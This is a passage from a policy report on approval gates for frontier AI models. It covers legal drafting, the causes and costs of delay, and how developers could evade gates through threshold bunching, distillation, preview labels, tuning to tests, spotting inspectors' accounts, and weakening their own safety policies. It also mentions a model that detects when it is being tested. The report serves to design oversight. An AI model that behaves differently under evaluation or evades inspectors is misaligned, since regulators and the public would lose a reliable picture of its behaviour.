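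An EU law that kept a model barred while the evidence was uncertain would be much safer from legal challenge than an American one subject to *Freedman*. If an EU institution failed to decide, the developer could formally call on it to act, and sue if it didn't respond within two months. But winning would only establish that the institution had to decide, and the model would stay barred in the meantime.

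### Drafting to survive a challenge

| Drafting choice | Challenge it answers | What it costs in strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Name the step, trigger and power to refuse in the statute | Lack of agency power | Congress must amend the law when developers find a new route |
| Test dangerous abilities and ignore opinions | Strict scrutiny | Mass persuasion mostly falls outside the gate |
| Leave research papers and source code alone | Prior restraint on publication | Dangerous techniques can spread to other developers |
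| Make the agency approve or sue by a fixed date | *Freedman* | A model may go ahead because officials are late or the evidence is unclear |
| Limit a state gate to release or use in that state | Interstate commerce | The state can't stop training elsewhere |
| Offer a hearing before revoking approval, except in emergencies | Due process | A doubtful model stays in use until the hearing |
| Keep filed evidence confidential | Trade secrets and forced publication | Outsiders can't check the certifier's work |

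Congress could set different defaults for different steps. It could require written approval before a large training run or the publication of weights, where the speech claim is weaker and the harm may be irreversible. For access through an interface, it could require the agency to approve or sue within, say, 60 days. Some dangerous models might then reach the public, but a stop order could still withdraw them.

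Congress could also write a fallback into the law. The main rule would bar every step until it was approved, and if a court held that *Freedman* applied, the approve-or-sue procedure would automatically replace that rule. A 1985 law on federal deficits contained a similar backup procedure, which the Supreme Court left in place when it struck down the main one in 1986. A fallback would prevent a ruling from eliminating the waiting requirement entirely, but it would also show developers what they could gain by suing.

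## How gates are delayed, and what delay costs

A lawsuit can suspend a gate for months, but most delays have more ordinary causes. The law may start late, the certifier may be slow, the applicant may withhold evidence or have to redo its work, or officials may withhold approval for political reasons. If the law starts late, companies go ahead without review. The other causes usually make the company wait, although it can go ahead if the certifier is slow and the law treats silence as consent.

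| Cause | Example | Length | Effect in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law starts late | EU duties for high-risk AI systems | 12 to 16 months | Companies may sell systems without the required assessment |
| The certifier is slow | American drug reviews in 1980 | A median of 32.5 months | New drugs stayed off the market |
| The applicant withholds or repeats work | The cap on Wells Fargo's assets, 2018 to 2025 | Seven years and four months | The bank could operate but not grow |
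| Officials keep the gate shut | EU approvals of modified crops, 1998 to 2004 | About five and a half years | The EU approved no new modified crop |

### Laws that start late

The EU requires companies to assess high-risk AI systems, such as those used for recruitment, before selling them. In most cases the company does the assessment itself. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI inside products such as medical devices. In July 2026, an amending law moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a postponement mainly because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

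That is a reasonable ground for waiting, but part of the delay's effect is permanent. The rules generally exempt systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, so the extra 16 months add to the number of systems that nobody may ever have to assess. A gate for frontier models with the same exemption would give developers a reason to finish their largest runs before the start date.

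A fixed delay also matters more when the technology changes quickly. Most duties in the draft SAFE AI Act would begin after 18 months. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about 11-fold in that time. The Sanders-Casar pause avoids this problem by stopping development until the rules exist, but then developers must wait longer if the rules are delayed.

Rules can take much longer to write than a legislature expects. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report. She warns of a gap if Congress overrides state AI laws before the federal tests meant to replace them exist. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal evaluator is ready.

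### Slow certifiers

American drug reviews were slow in the 1980s largely because the FDA had too few reviewers. In 1992, Congress let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications, and the agency agreed to targets for review times in return. The FDA hired hundreds of people, and reviews took roughly half as long by the end of the decade.

Staff shortages explain only part of the delay. In a 2017 study of high-risk medical devices, the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first device of a new type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA review than later ones. The device's technical novelty explained little of the difference, but reviews became considerably shorter after the agency published guidelines on the evidence it wanted. A new certifier of frontier models would probably be short of both staff and guidelines, so its first reviews would be a poor guide to how long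 later ones would take.

### Wells Fargo's seven years

On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank's employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' knowledge. The Fed blamed the bank's strategy of pursuing growth without adequately controlling risk.

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) set the conditions for lifting the cap on Wells Fargo's assets. The bank had to write plans to improve board oversight and risk management, get the Fed to accept them, and carry them out. Outside experts acceptable to the Fed then had to review the improvements. The cap applied to average assets over two quarters, so a brief surge in deposits would not necessarily breach it. The cap would stay in place until the Fed confirmed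 in writing that the bank had met every condition.

Under the order, the outside review was expected by 30 September 2018. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* reports that Tim Sloan, then chief executive, told analysts on the night the cap was announced that the bank might satisfy the Fed by that date. In May he expected the cap to last into early 2019. By early 2019, the bank expected it to last beyond the end of that year.

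*The Real Wells Fargo* (2020) explains much of the early delay, and its dates show how long each side took. The Democratic majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee wrote the report, which the committee had not officially adopted.

| Period | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February to 3 April 2018 | The bank wrote its first plans | 60 |
| 3 April to 7 May 2018 | The Fed reviewed them and found them "materially incomplete" | 34 |
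| 7 May to 31 October 2018 | The bank revised them, after two extensions | 177 |
| 31 October 2018 to 11 March 2019 | The Fed reviewed the revised plans and rejected them | 131 |

The bank accounted for 237 of those 402 days. It deserves most of the blame, since Fed staff had met with it regularly and explained what the plans should contain. But even with a poor applicant, the Fed, as certifier, accounted for the other 165 days, about two-fifths of the time.

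In a related case, Wells Fargo had also withheld evidence from a reviewer, the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Under separate 2016 orders from two other regulators, the firm had to examine the bank's sales practices. The bank refused to hand over some board minutes and emails from its chief executive, citing the confidentiality of legal advice. An official at one of the regulators later wrote that the refusal had affected the firm's tests and its understanding of what had caused the problems. A developer of frontier models could make similar claims about legal advice or trade secrets. A gate should therefore pause the review deadline while evidence is missing, and let the certifier refuse approval if the applicant won't produce it.

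The cap gave Wells Fargo a strong reason to finish quickly, but the bank still couldn't produce an acceptable plan. This suggests that incompetence caused more of the delay than stalling did. Stalling would be a greater danger under a law that let the applicant proceed once a deadline passed.

The Fed lifted the cap on 30 May 2025 and announced the decision on 3 June. The Federal Reserve (2025) said it had examined the bank's improvements and the outside experts' assessments, and made its own assessment of governance and risk management. Its *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* shows that the Board of Governors made the decision on the recommendation of the San Francisco Reserve Bank and the Fed's head of supervision. The other requirements remained until March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the whole case after a second outside review. Under the 2018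 order, that review was to assess whether the improvements worked and would last.

Checking the outside experts' work and then making a separate assessment is a good model for AI because it doesn't depend on one assessor. The secrecy is a worse model. The conditions were public, but the Fed's detailed demands and the bank's progress were confidential, so investors couldn't tell how close the bank was to meeting the conditions, and the public couldn't tell whether the Fed was being too strict or too patient. American Banker quotes David Zaring, a professor at the Wharton School, calling the Fed's handling "problematically untransparent".

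Wells Fargo's market value fell from nearly $300 billion at the end of 2017 to $157 billion five years later. Bank of America's fell by 12% over the same period, and JPMorgan Chase's rose slightly. The scandals must explain part of Wells Fargo's loss, but the cap did restrict its business. The bank turned away some deposits from large institutions to leave room for ordinary customers' deposits, and was less able to expand its trading and its financing for companies.

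### Boeing's monthly limit

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. On 24 January the FAA announced that it would not allow any increase in MAX production, or approve new production lines, until it was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality problems (FAA, 2024). This capped production at 38 aircraft a month.

The FAA set no date for lifting the limit. Mike Whitaker, then its head, said there was "no goal, no timeline", according to Airways. Agency staff would instead keep inspectors in the factories and watch six measures of Boeing's performance in real time, including parts shortages and hours spent on rework.

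| Date | Monthly rate | Evidence | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 38, as a limit | None; the limit followed the accident | – |
| October 2025 | 42 | Reviews of the production lines | FAA safety inspectors |
| May 2026 | 47 | A trial of the production system at that rate, then a final review | Boeing ran the trial; the FAA conducted the review with it |
| Second half of 2027, as planned | 52 | Steady output at 47 and a certified new line, among other things | The FAA must audit the new line |

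Fortune (2025) reported the increase to 42 a month after "extensive reviews" by the inspectors. For the next increase, Boeing tested its system at a rate of 47 a month before the FAA's final review, according to AviationPros. Boeing's *737 'off and rolling' toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026) announced the successful review in May 2026. Accounts differ on whether a formal cap still applied by then. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* reported that output was still capped at 42, while AviationPros treated the cap as having ended the previous October. Either way, Boeing went through an FAA review before the increase.

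The FAA restored another of Boeing's privileges gradually. FAA (2025) announced that from 29 September 2025 Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to fly, for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the agency would issue them in alternate weeks. This freed inspectors to watch production while the FAA still examined a regular sample of aircraft itself. An AI certifier could similarly let a trusted developer evaluate every second minor update and have officials evaluate the rest.

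The limit of 38 aircraft a month probably cost Boeing less than it seems, because actual production was well below it for much of 2024. The factory also fell behind the later approvals. *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (CAPA) reports that in October 2026 Boeing was still trying to make 47 a month reliably, and expected to succeed only in 2027. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that as of 23 November the FAA still had to audit the new line in Everett before deliveries from it could begin. Anyone estimating what a gate costs should first check whether the applicant could have gone ahead without it, because an AI developer waiting for approval may also be waiting for chips or electricity.

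Boeing's rate increases are between 10% and 12% each, so inspectors can learn a good deal about the next rate from results at the current one. Evaluators have to extrapolate much further from earlier evidence when training compute increases fourfold.

### The standstill on modified crops

From October 1998 to May 2004, the EU approved no new genetically modified crop. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing modified products. The Commission could approve an application when governments couldn't agree, but for years it avoided pushing applications to that stage. A crop stayed barred while its application was undecided, so nobody had to refuse it or defend a refusal.

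The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's delays in approving genetically modified crops. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, which caused "undue delay". It also found undue delay in 24 of 27 individual applications. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe, or dispute the EU's right to require approval. It rejected the EU's argument that caution and the need for better legislation justified the delay, but left open whether a moratorium could be lawful in other circumstances, such as when important new scientific evidence emerges.

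The EU had already adopted its labelling rules by the time of the ruling, which came more than two years after approvals resumed with a modified sweetcorn. An outside court can establish that officials behaved badly, but may do so too late to help the applicant. A lead in frontier models lasts about a year, so a remedy that slow would be almost useless to a developer.

The governments had a respectable aim, since many voters wanted labels. They could have pursued it openly by passing a temporary suspension with a stated reason and an end date. Since 2015, EU law has let individual countries ban growing a genetically modified crop for reasons such as farm policy or land use, which separates the political decision from the scientific one. An AI law could likewise let elected officials suspend approvals for a fixed period by a public vote, while forbidding the certifier to leave applications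 undecided.

### How much a review slows growth

How much a review slows AI development depends on how long it takes, how large an increase each review covers, and how much work can continue in the meantime. Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, roughly the recent pace, and a law requires a review before each fourfold increase. Without reviews, a fourfold increase takes ln 4 ÷ ln 5 years, or about 10.3 months. If a review adds r months to each step, compute grows each year by a factor of 4^(12 ÷ (10.3 + r)).

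| Length of review | Annual growth if no work overlaps | Time to grow 100-fold | Annual growth if all preparation overlaps | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5-fold | 2.9 years | 5-fold | 2.9 years |
| 2 months | 3.9-fold | 3.4 years | 5-fold | 2.9 years |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 4.5 years | 5-fold | 2.9 years |
| 18 months | 1.8-fold | 7.8 years | 2.5-fold | 5 years |

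The figures without overlap assume that growth would otherwise be smooth and would resume at its old rate after a review, without catching up. They also assume that the developer does no work on the next step during a review and passes each review at the first attempt. With complete overlap, the developer prepares the next step while the certifier reviews the last one, so a review causes delay only if it takes longer than 10.3 months. If each review takes 18 months, the developer can take one step every 18 months.

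Actual results would usually fall between these two cases. A developer can build data centres, buy chips and prepare data during a review, and might then finish the next step faster. But some submissions will fail. If a third of submissions fail and each failure means another two-month review, total review time averages three months, not counting the time needed to fix problems, and growth without overlap falls to about 3.5-fold.

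A review of a given length slows growth more when the steps between reviews are smaller. If each review takes two months and scaling stops during it, twofold steps would cut growth to about 3.2-fold a year, and tenfold steps to about 4.2-fold. A legislature that wants small steps therefore needs a certifier that can finish reviews quickly.

These figures also overstate the effect on capability, because developers would keep finding more efficient training methods. If efficiency tripled every year regardless, an 18-month review without overlap would still let effective compute grow about 5.4-fold a year, compared with 15-fold without review.

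Developing the next model while the last one is still being evaluated makes the evaluation less useful for safety. If a developer finishes designing its next model before the evaluation is complete, the results can stop the next training run but come too late to improve the design. It seems reasonable to let construction and data preparation overlap with the review, but not training.

### The case against delay

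In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the classic argument against slow drug approval. He found that the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half after a 1962 law began requiring proof that drugs work. He estimated that patients lost much more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and also occurred in other countries.

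Later evidence is stronger because it compares faster reviews with slower ones under broadly the same standard. In a 2008 study of the FDA's user fees, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was 56,000 years.

Officials also have lopsided incentives. If they approve a dangerous drug, its victims can be identified and the officials may lose their jobs. People who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it exists. The same could happen with AI used in medicine or driving. If driverless cars cause as few serious injuries as Waymo's record suggests, a slow permit process also leads to avoidable deaths.

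Delay can also favour established companies. A large developer can keep selling its current model while the next one waits, but a newcomer has to pay its staff before it has anything to sell. Stern found that small companies were less likely to be the first to introduce a new type of medical device, which fits this concern. Requiring a review at each increase in scale could make the problem worse. A newcomer that had trained with 10^25 operations would need four reviews to reach 10^27 in fourfold steps, even if its rivals were already there.

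But a gate can also put the leader at a disadvantage. The caps on Wells Fargo and Boeing held back two of the largest companies in their industries while their rivals remained free to grow. If only the most advanced developer needs a review, because it reaches each new level first, smaller companies have time to catch up.

### Time spent on analysis

The main reply to the case against delay is that gates exist to allow time for analysis. If a developer spends two months testing a model, finds that it deceives users and fixes the fault, the wait was useful. Reviewers who are short of time may miss such faults. Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely than others to need serious safety warnings or be withdrawn later. FDA officials disputed the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

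Carpenter's findings are compatible with those on user fees. The fees paid for more reviewers, so they could shorten the time applications waited for attention, while Carpenter's results concern officials who may have rushed the analysis itself. A law should try hard to eliminate waiting time and be much more cautious about cutting the time spent on analysis.

The comparison with drugs also understates the possible benefit of delaying AI. A dangerous drug harms the people who take it, whereas a dangerous model could harm people who never used it. As an invented example, suppose a model would bring $1 billion in benefits each month and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. A two-month review that forfeits $2 billion is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. An 18-month review would forfeit $18 billion, so it would need to reduce that chance by more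 than 1.8 points.

### Remedies for delay

The most direct way to speed up a slow certifier is to give it more money. An annual levy of $20 million on each of five frontier developers would raise $100 million, about what a House draft would give CAISI each year, by Khan's reading. The levy would add little to the cost of training a leading model. Congress should set it by law, and developers should owe it whatever the certifier decides, so that they can't threaten to withhold it.

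A fixed deadline helps if the law counts the certifier's time separately from the developer's. The certifier should have to request everything it needs at the start, unless new evidence appears, and publish how often it misses deadlines. The law could allow one short extension when an important problem emerges late, to reduce hurried decisions. The FDA, for example, can extend its target date by three months when a company submits a major amendment.

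Under rolling review, a certifier examines evidence as it becomes available. The EU's medicines agency began reviewing data on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine in October 2020, before the companies had formally applied. It recommended approval on 21 December, three weeks after the application arrived. An AI certifier could examine the developer's security, containment and test plans during training, and test checkpoints as they appeared. If four months of a six-month review ran alongside development, annual growth in the example would be 3.9-fold instead of 2.8-fold. The certifier would still have to repeat the important tests on the finished model.

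When a gate closes after an accident, officials should publish the criteria for reopening it. The Fed and the FAA made their conditions partly public, but much still depended on whether officials found the evidence acceptable. After an AI incident, the certifier could require the developer to show that it had identified the cause, that the new safeguard had stopped a stated number of attempts to repeat the incident, and that an independent team had reproduced the result. Officials who refuse to reopen the gate should list what the developer still has to do, and publish a version of the list that omits secrets.

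If the criteria are published, an applicant may concentrate on satisfying them and neglect the underlying fault. The House committee's staff accused Wells Fargo's leaders of focusing on lifting the cap rather than on correcting the bank's weaknesses. The certifier should therefore be able to refuse for a reason outside the published criteria, provided it explains the danger and the developer can appeal.

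More money and better tests would have done little to end the EU's standstill on crops, because the obstacle was political. A public register showing how long each application had waited, and who had to act on it next, would at least have made it easier to identify the governments responsible. The law could also transfer an overdue application to another official, who would have to approve or refuse it by a fixed date and give reasons.

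## How gates are evaded

A developer facing a long wait may look for a way around the gate, and many of these ways are legal. If the law restricts a "release" or a "new model", the company can arrange its work so that the term doesn't apply. Government departments do this too when they want a product quickly.

### Growing inside the trial stage

American law restricts how many weapons the Pentagon can build before it tests them in realistic conditions. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars a major weapons programme from going beyond "low-rate initial production" until it completes operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who is independent of the programme, must also first report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

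The law sets strict rules for testing. The director must approve the plan in writing, computer simulation alone doesn't count, and the manufacturer's staff can take part only in work they would also do in combat. The director must then report to Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. But the findings don't have to be favourable, so the Pentagon may start full production of a weapon that did badly once Congress has received the report.

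The limit on quantity is much looser. Section 4231 of the U.S. Code defines low-rate production as the minimum quantity needed to supply the tests, set up a production base, and allow "an orderly increase in the production rate". The last of these purposes lets output grow during the trial stage. The official who approves the weapon's development also sets the quantity and can raise it later. If the quantity exceeds 10% of the planned total, the Pentagon only has to give reasons.

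The F-35 fighter shows how far a programme can grow under these rules before full-rate production is approved. The Pentagon gave that approval in March 2024. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the programme had by then delivered over 990 aircraft to the American services and foreign buyers. It had been building them at or near the full rate for several years. Defense One's *F-35 finally approved for full-rate production, years late* (2024) put that rate at 156 a year and called the decision "more of a technicality". For comparison, 10% of the 2,470 aircraft the Pentagon plans to buy for itself is 247.

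Operational testing had begun in 2018 but stalled because a simulator was years late. The programme needed the simulator to recreate enemy defences too complex to reproduce in the air. It ran the last 64 test scenarios only in September 2023, and the director's report, which is classified, followed in February 2024. By then, a bad report could have led to repairs but was very unlikely to reduce the size of the fleet.

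The Pentagon had reasons to continue. Stopping the line for several years would have been very expensive, and the obstacle was a late simulator rather than a known fault that made the aircraft useless. But a firm limit would have given everyone involved a much stronger reason to finish the simulator.

AI developers can grow in a similar way because they decide what to call a preview. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview", and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. No law required OpenAI to wait, but if one had exempted previews, the label could have covered ChatGPT throughout that growth. The FRONTIER Act's exemption for evaluation access leaves a similar gap because the definition doesn't limit how many people may have that access.

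The law could counter this evasion with a hard cap on the trial stage, such as 500 users for six months, with a limit on their total use of the model. Access would end on the last day unless the certifier had accepted the results. Only the certifier should be able to raise the cap, since an official responsible for making the programme succeed will usually find a reason to raise it.

### Exemptions and waivers

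The Pentagon avoided the testing requirement altogether for its defence against long-range missiles. In January 2002, the Secretary of Defense combined the existing projects into one research and development effort under the Missile Defense Agency. That December, the president ordered the agency to start fielding a system in 2004. According to GAO's *Missile Defense*, a February 2004 report, the Pentagon's test office had earlier concluded that test results supported further development but not deployment. GAO also found that no component due for fielding by September 2004 had been flight-tested in its deployed configuration.

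GAO then recommended independent, realistic tests of each version that the agency fielded. The Pentagon refused, saying that the law required operational testing only to support a decision on full-rate production and that it had no duty to test "developmental items" in this way. GAO's *Missile Defense* (April 2004) points out that under the agency's approach a full-rate decision "may never occur". The Pentagon could therefore keep a weapon on alert indefinitely without a waiver by calling it developmental.

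By the end of 2005 the agency had fielded ten of these interceptors. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) found that nobody could estimate how well the system would perform, because the agency had not completed a successful end-to-end test with hardware like what it was fielding. The agency's own audits found unclear design requirements and poorly controlled design changes. The agency could also revise its cost, quantity and performance goals if it was going to miss them.

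Producing interceptors before testing them proved expensive. The agency found a design problem in a new type of interceptor already in production, and GAO reported in 2012 that the cost of the flight tests to confirm its capability had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion. A later GAO report, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said that producing interceptors before completing the tests had contributed to a delay of six and a half years and about $1.75 billion in extra cost. The Pentagon still didn't change its approach when auditors suggested holding production of another design until one intercept test succeeded. It replied that waiting would endanger its target of 44 interceptors by the end of 2017, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *More Problems with U.S. Missile Defense Interceptors*.

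A president who feared a North Korean missile could reasonably have preferred an unproven defence to none. That is an argument for a waiver, which someone has to sign and defend. The Pentagon avoided having to make that argument by treating the system as permanently under development, which also made the system harder for others to judge. In *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, the watchdog group POGO says that the director of testing had to negotiate for test data piece by piece.

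In December 2017, 13 years after the missile defence system was first fielded, Congress amended section 4171 to cover elements of the system by name. The condition still applies only when production goes beyond low-rate production. The weapon's use would be a better trigger. If soldiers rely on a weapon, or the public relies on a model, the law should treat it as deployed, whatever its maker calls it.

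Another American rule shows what an acceptable waiver might look like. Since 2022, weapons programmes that use one fixed-price contract for both development and early production may order only one low-rate batch. A senior official can waive this limit but must send Congress written reasons within 30 days. A parallel waiver for warships still requires some evidence, because the official must certify that the basic design is complete. Neither waiver has to be public or expire. A waiver for a frontier model should be public and expire, perhaps after 90 days, and renewal should require new reasons. The certifier could publish the model's name, the condition waived and the official responsible while keeping sensitive details secret.

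### Staying under the line

French companies have a strong reason to stay below 50 employees, because at 50 they must take on many duties, including a works council and profit-sharing. In a 2016 study, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms with just under 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the rules cost larger firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

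Some of these firms stopped hiring. Others may have misreported their headcount, because the spike is sharper in the figures firms give the tax authorities than in payroll records. A regulator can catch false reports by checking them against another record, but it needs a different remedy for firms that legally stay at 49 employees.

A compute threshold would probably produce similar bunching. If a gate applied at 10^26 operations, a developer could plan a run of 9.5 × 10^25. This matters mainly if the developer then makes up the lost capability in a way the law doesn't count. Cumulative counting covers a run split into stages, but at least three other ways to evade the gate remain.

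The first way to evade a gate is to train several models and sell them as one. Four specialist models trained with 9 × 10^25 operations each would use 3.6 × 10^26 in total, yet each would fall below the threshold. A service that sends each request to the right specialist could do much of what one larger model does. The law could add up the operations used to train models that a developer intends to work as a single system, though it would need an exception for small components such as spam filters.

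A developer could also evade a gate through distillation, by keeping a large model inside the company and selling a smaller one trained on its answers. The FRONTIER Act counts later training of an existing model, but a distilled model can start from fresh weights. A stronger rule would treat a model as derived if its developer deliberately trained it on a gated model's outputs, and would apply the gate until tests showed that the dangerous abilities had not carried over. It should cover only deliberate use, because AI-written text is now all over the internet and almost every new model learns from some of it.

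A company can also move the work to an affiliate. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together, but the US House of Representatives text defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition covers a subsidiary's subsidiary but might not cover a subsidiary the company owns directly. A court might well read it more broadly, and Congress could fix it by adding "directly or". A test based only on control is also too narrow, because two independent companies could each pay for half of a model and share the weights. The law should count them together for that model.

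Developers can evade gates based on multiples by scaling up in smaller steps. Suppose a law requires evaluation before a fourfold increase in training compute over the developer's last model. Two increases of 3.9 times would multiply compute by about 15 without any evaluation. The law should therefore measure each increase from the last model that the certifier accepted.

A regulator also needs to know about training runs just below the threshold. Developers could file a one-page notice for every run above a tenth of the threshold, and inspectors could check a random sample against electricity bills and cloud providers' records. If the notices showed a cluster of runs at 95% of the threshold, inspectors would know to look there first.

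### Tailoring the product to the test

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed.

The laboratory test could not have exposed this. The first strong evidence came in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on ordinary drives and found up to 35 times the legal limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but regulators tested the cars again and found little improvement. They then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the difference between laboratory and road emissions. The refusal put pressure on Volkswagen that a fine for its old cars might not have, shortly before the employee's disclosure in August 2015.

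AI developers can tailor a model to a test without intending to deceive a regulator. In April 2025, Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. The ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the version Meta released. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but many readers missed it. A developer could similarly train a model heavily on a certifier's published questions, so that it refuses those requests but answers slightly different ones.

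The certifier should record a digital fingerprint of the weights it tests, which would reveal whether the developer later substituted others. New instructions, tools or filters can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, so the certifier needs to test the product that customers use as well, with questions the developer hasn't seen. The EU similarly added road tests to its approval procedure for cars in 2017, after the Volkswagen scandal.

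Inspectors must also be hard to recognise. Uber used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers in cities such as Portland, Oregon. Uber then showed those officials a false version of its app with cars that didn't exist. An AI company could deceive inspectors in the same way if it knew which accounts were theirs, so certifiers should buy access through ordinary accounts and change them often.

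None of this solves the harder problem of a model that detects when it is being tested. An inspector's questions would have to resemble ordinary use so closely that neither the company nor the model could tell the difference.

### Rewriting one's own standard

A company that writes its own standard can change it when it becomes inconvenient. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

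Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The developer that stopped would also fall behind the frontier and lose some of its ability to do useful safety research. The company thought that the strongest safeguards might be impossible for any developer to achieve alone, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. OpenAI had already added a similar escape clause to its framework in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

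The argument about a lone pause is serious, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A pledge to stop does little good if it lapses when rivals are close, because that is when a company will most want to continue. Anthropic broke no law, announced the change openly, and later voluntarily delayed a training run. The change is still good evidence that a legislature can't rely on a voluntary commitment to hold when competition increases.

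Laws that enforce a company's own framework have this weakness too. The FRONTIER Act, like the state laws, would let a large developer change its framework first and explain the change afterwards. But a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for all frameworks, which would limit how far a developer could weaken its own. Whether that helps depends on whether the requirements include a condition for stopping.

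A better law would let a company strengthen its framework at once but require the certifier's agreement to weaken it. The weaker version would apply only to models whose training began afterwards. This would slow some sensible corrections, such as removing a test that the company has found to be useless, but the certifier could approve these quickly if the company replaced the test with a better one.

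### Internal use and work abroad

A gate on release has no effect on a developer that doesn't release anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Sutskever has since suggested that the company might release something earlier. Under a law that covered only release, the company could have followed its original plan and built the most powerful system in the world before anyone had to evaluate it, though the plan wasn't an attempt to avoid regulation.

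A company can also make money from a model without releasing it. Under the FRONTIER Act, deployment means making the model available to a third party, so a developer could use a secret model to trade shares or write software for sale without deploying it. A gate should therefore cover internal use beyond testing, with a low limit on how many copies the company can run before acceptance. Inspectors could check that limit against the company's records of how it uses its chips, but they would need regular access to those records.

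Companies can also move to another state or country, as Uber did when it took its self-driving cars to Arizona. In 2016 another American company, Rational Vaccines, tested an experimental herpes vaccine on about 20 people on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. Most were Americans or Britons who had flown in for the injections. Neither the FDA nor an ethics board had approved the trial.

The FDA limits evasion through foreign trials by accepting them as evidence only if they had ethical review and met recognised standards of conduct. A company whose trial falls short may have to repeat the work before it can sell the drug in the United States. An AI law could similarly bar a model from the market unless its developer can show that it passed equivalent checks at every earlier step, wherever those checks took place.

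This would work well for a developer that wants American or European customers, as nearly all large ones do, but it wouldn't stop one that plans to use its model privately or publish the weights from abroad. To stop those developers, a country would need agreements with other governments or control over the supply of chips.

### Exempting what already exists

New laws often exempt existing systems, partly because their owners would otherwise fight the law. The US Clean Air Act's rules on new sources of pollution, adopted in the 1970s, let old power stations avoid strict permits until their owners made a major modification. Legislators expected the old stations to wear out, but many owners repaired them instead.

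Between 1988 and 2000, Duke Energy replaced or redesigned 29 sets of boiler tubes at its coal plants so that they could run for more hours each day. The company argued that these were not modifications, because the plants would emit no more pollution per hour. But they could emit more per year. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could count annual emissions. The parties settled in 2015, 15 years after the case began.

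An exempt AI model could change in much the same way. A developer might leave the weights unchanged but let the model work for days instead of minutes, or run a thousand times as many copies. If the law defined a model by its weights alone, the exemption would still apply. An exemption should cover only the way people used the system on the day the law passed, including the number of users and the length of its tasks.

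The exemption for existing models should also end. The EU's two-year limit for general-purpose models seems a good compromise. To keep developers from rushing to release models before it takes effect, the law could exempt only those released before the bill was introduced.

### Making evasion unprofitable

The main counters differ a good deal in how well they are likely to work.

| Counter-design | Likely strength | How a determined developer might still get through |
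|---|---|---|
| Counting runs, affiliates and linked models together | Strong | Cooperating with a company it doesn't control |
| Extending the gate to derived models | Moderate | Hiding where the training data came from |
| A hard cap on the trial stage | Strong | Lobbying to raise the cap when tests run late |
| Public waivers that expire | Moderate | Persuading officials to renew them repeatedly |
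| Approval before a company weakens its own standard | Strong | Writing a vague standard at the start |
| Random tests of the product in use | Strong for released models | Keeping the model inside the company |
| Market access only with evidence of earlier steps | Strong for commercial developers | Doing without that market |
| An end date for exemptions | Moderate | Publishing the weights before that date |

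Most gates depend on someone finding out what the company has done. Random inspection suits violations that last. If inspectors visit a random quarter of large computing sites every three months, they have a 68% chance of visiting a given site at least once in a year (1 − 0.75^4). If they visit only a tenth of sites each quarter, the chance falls to 34%. Inspection is much less useful against an act that takes a moment, such as publishing a model's weights.

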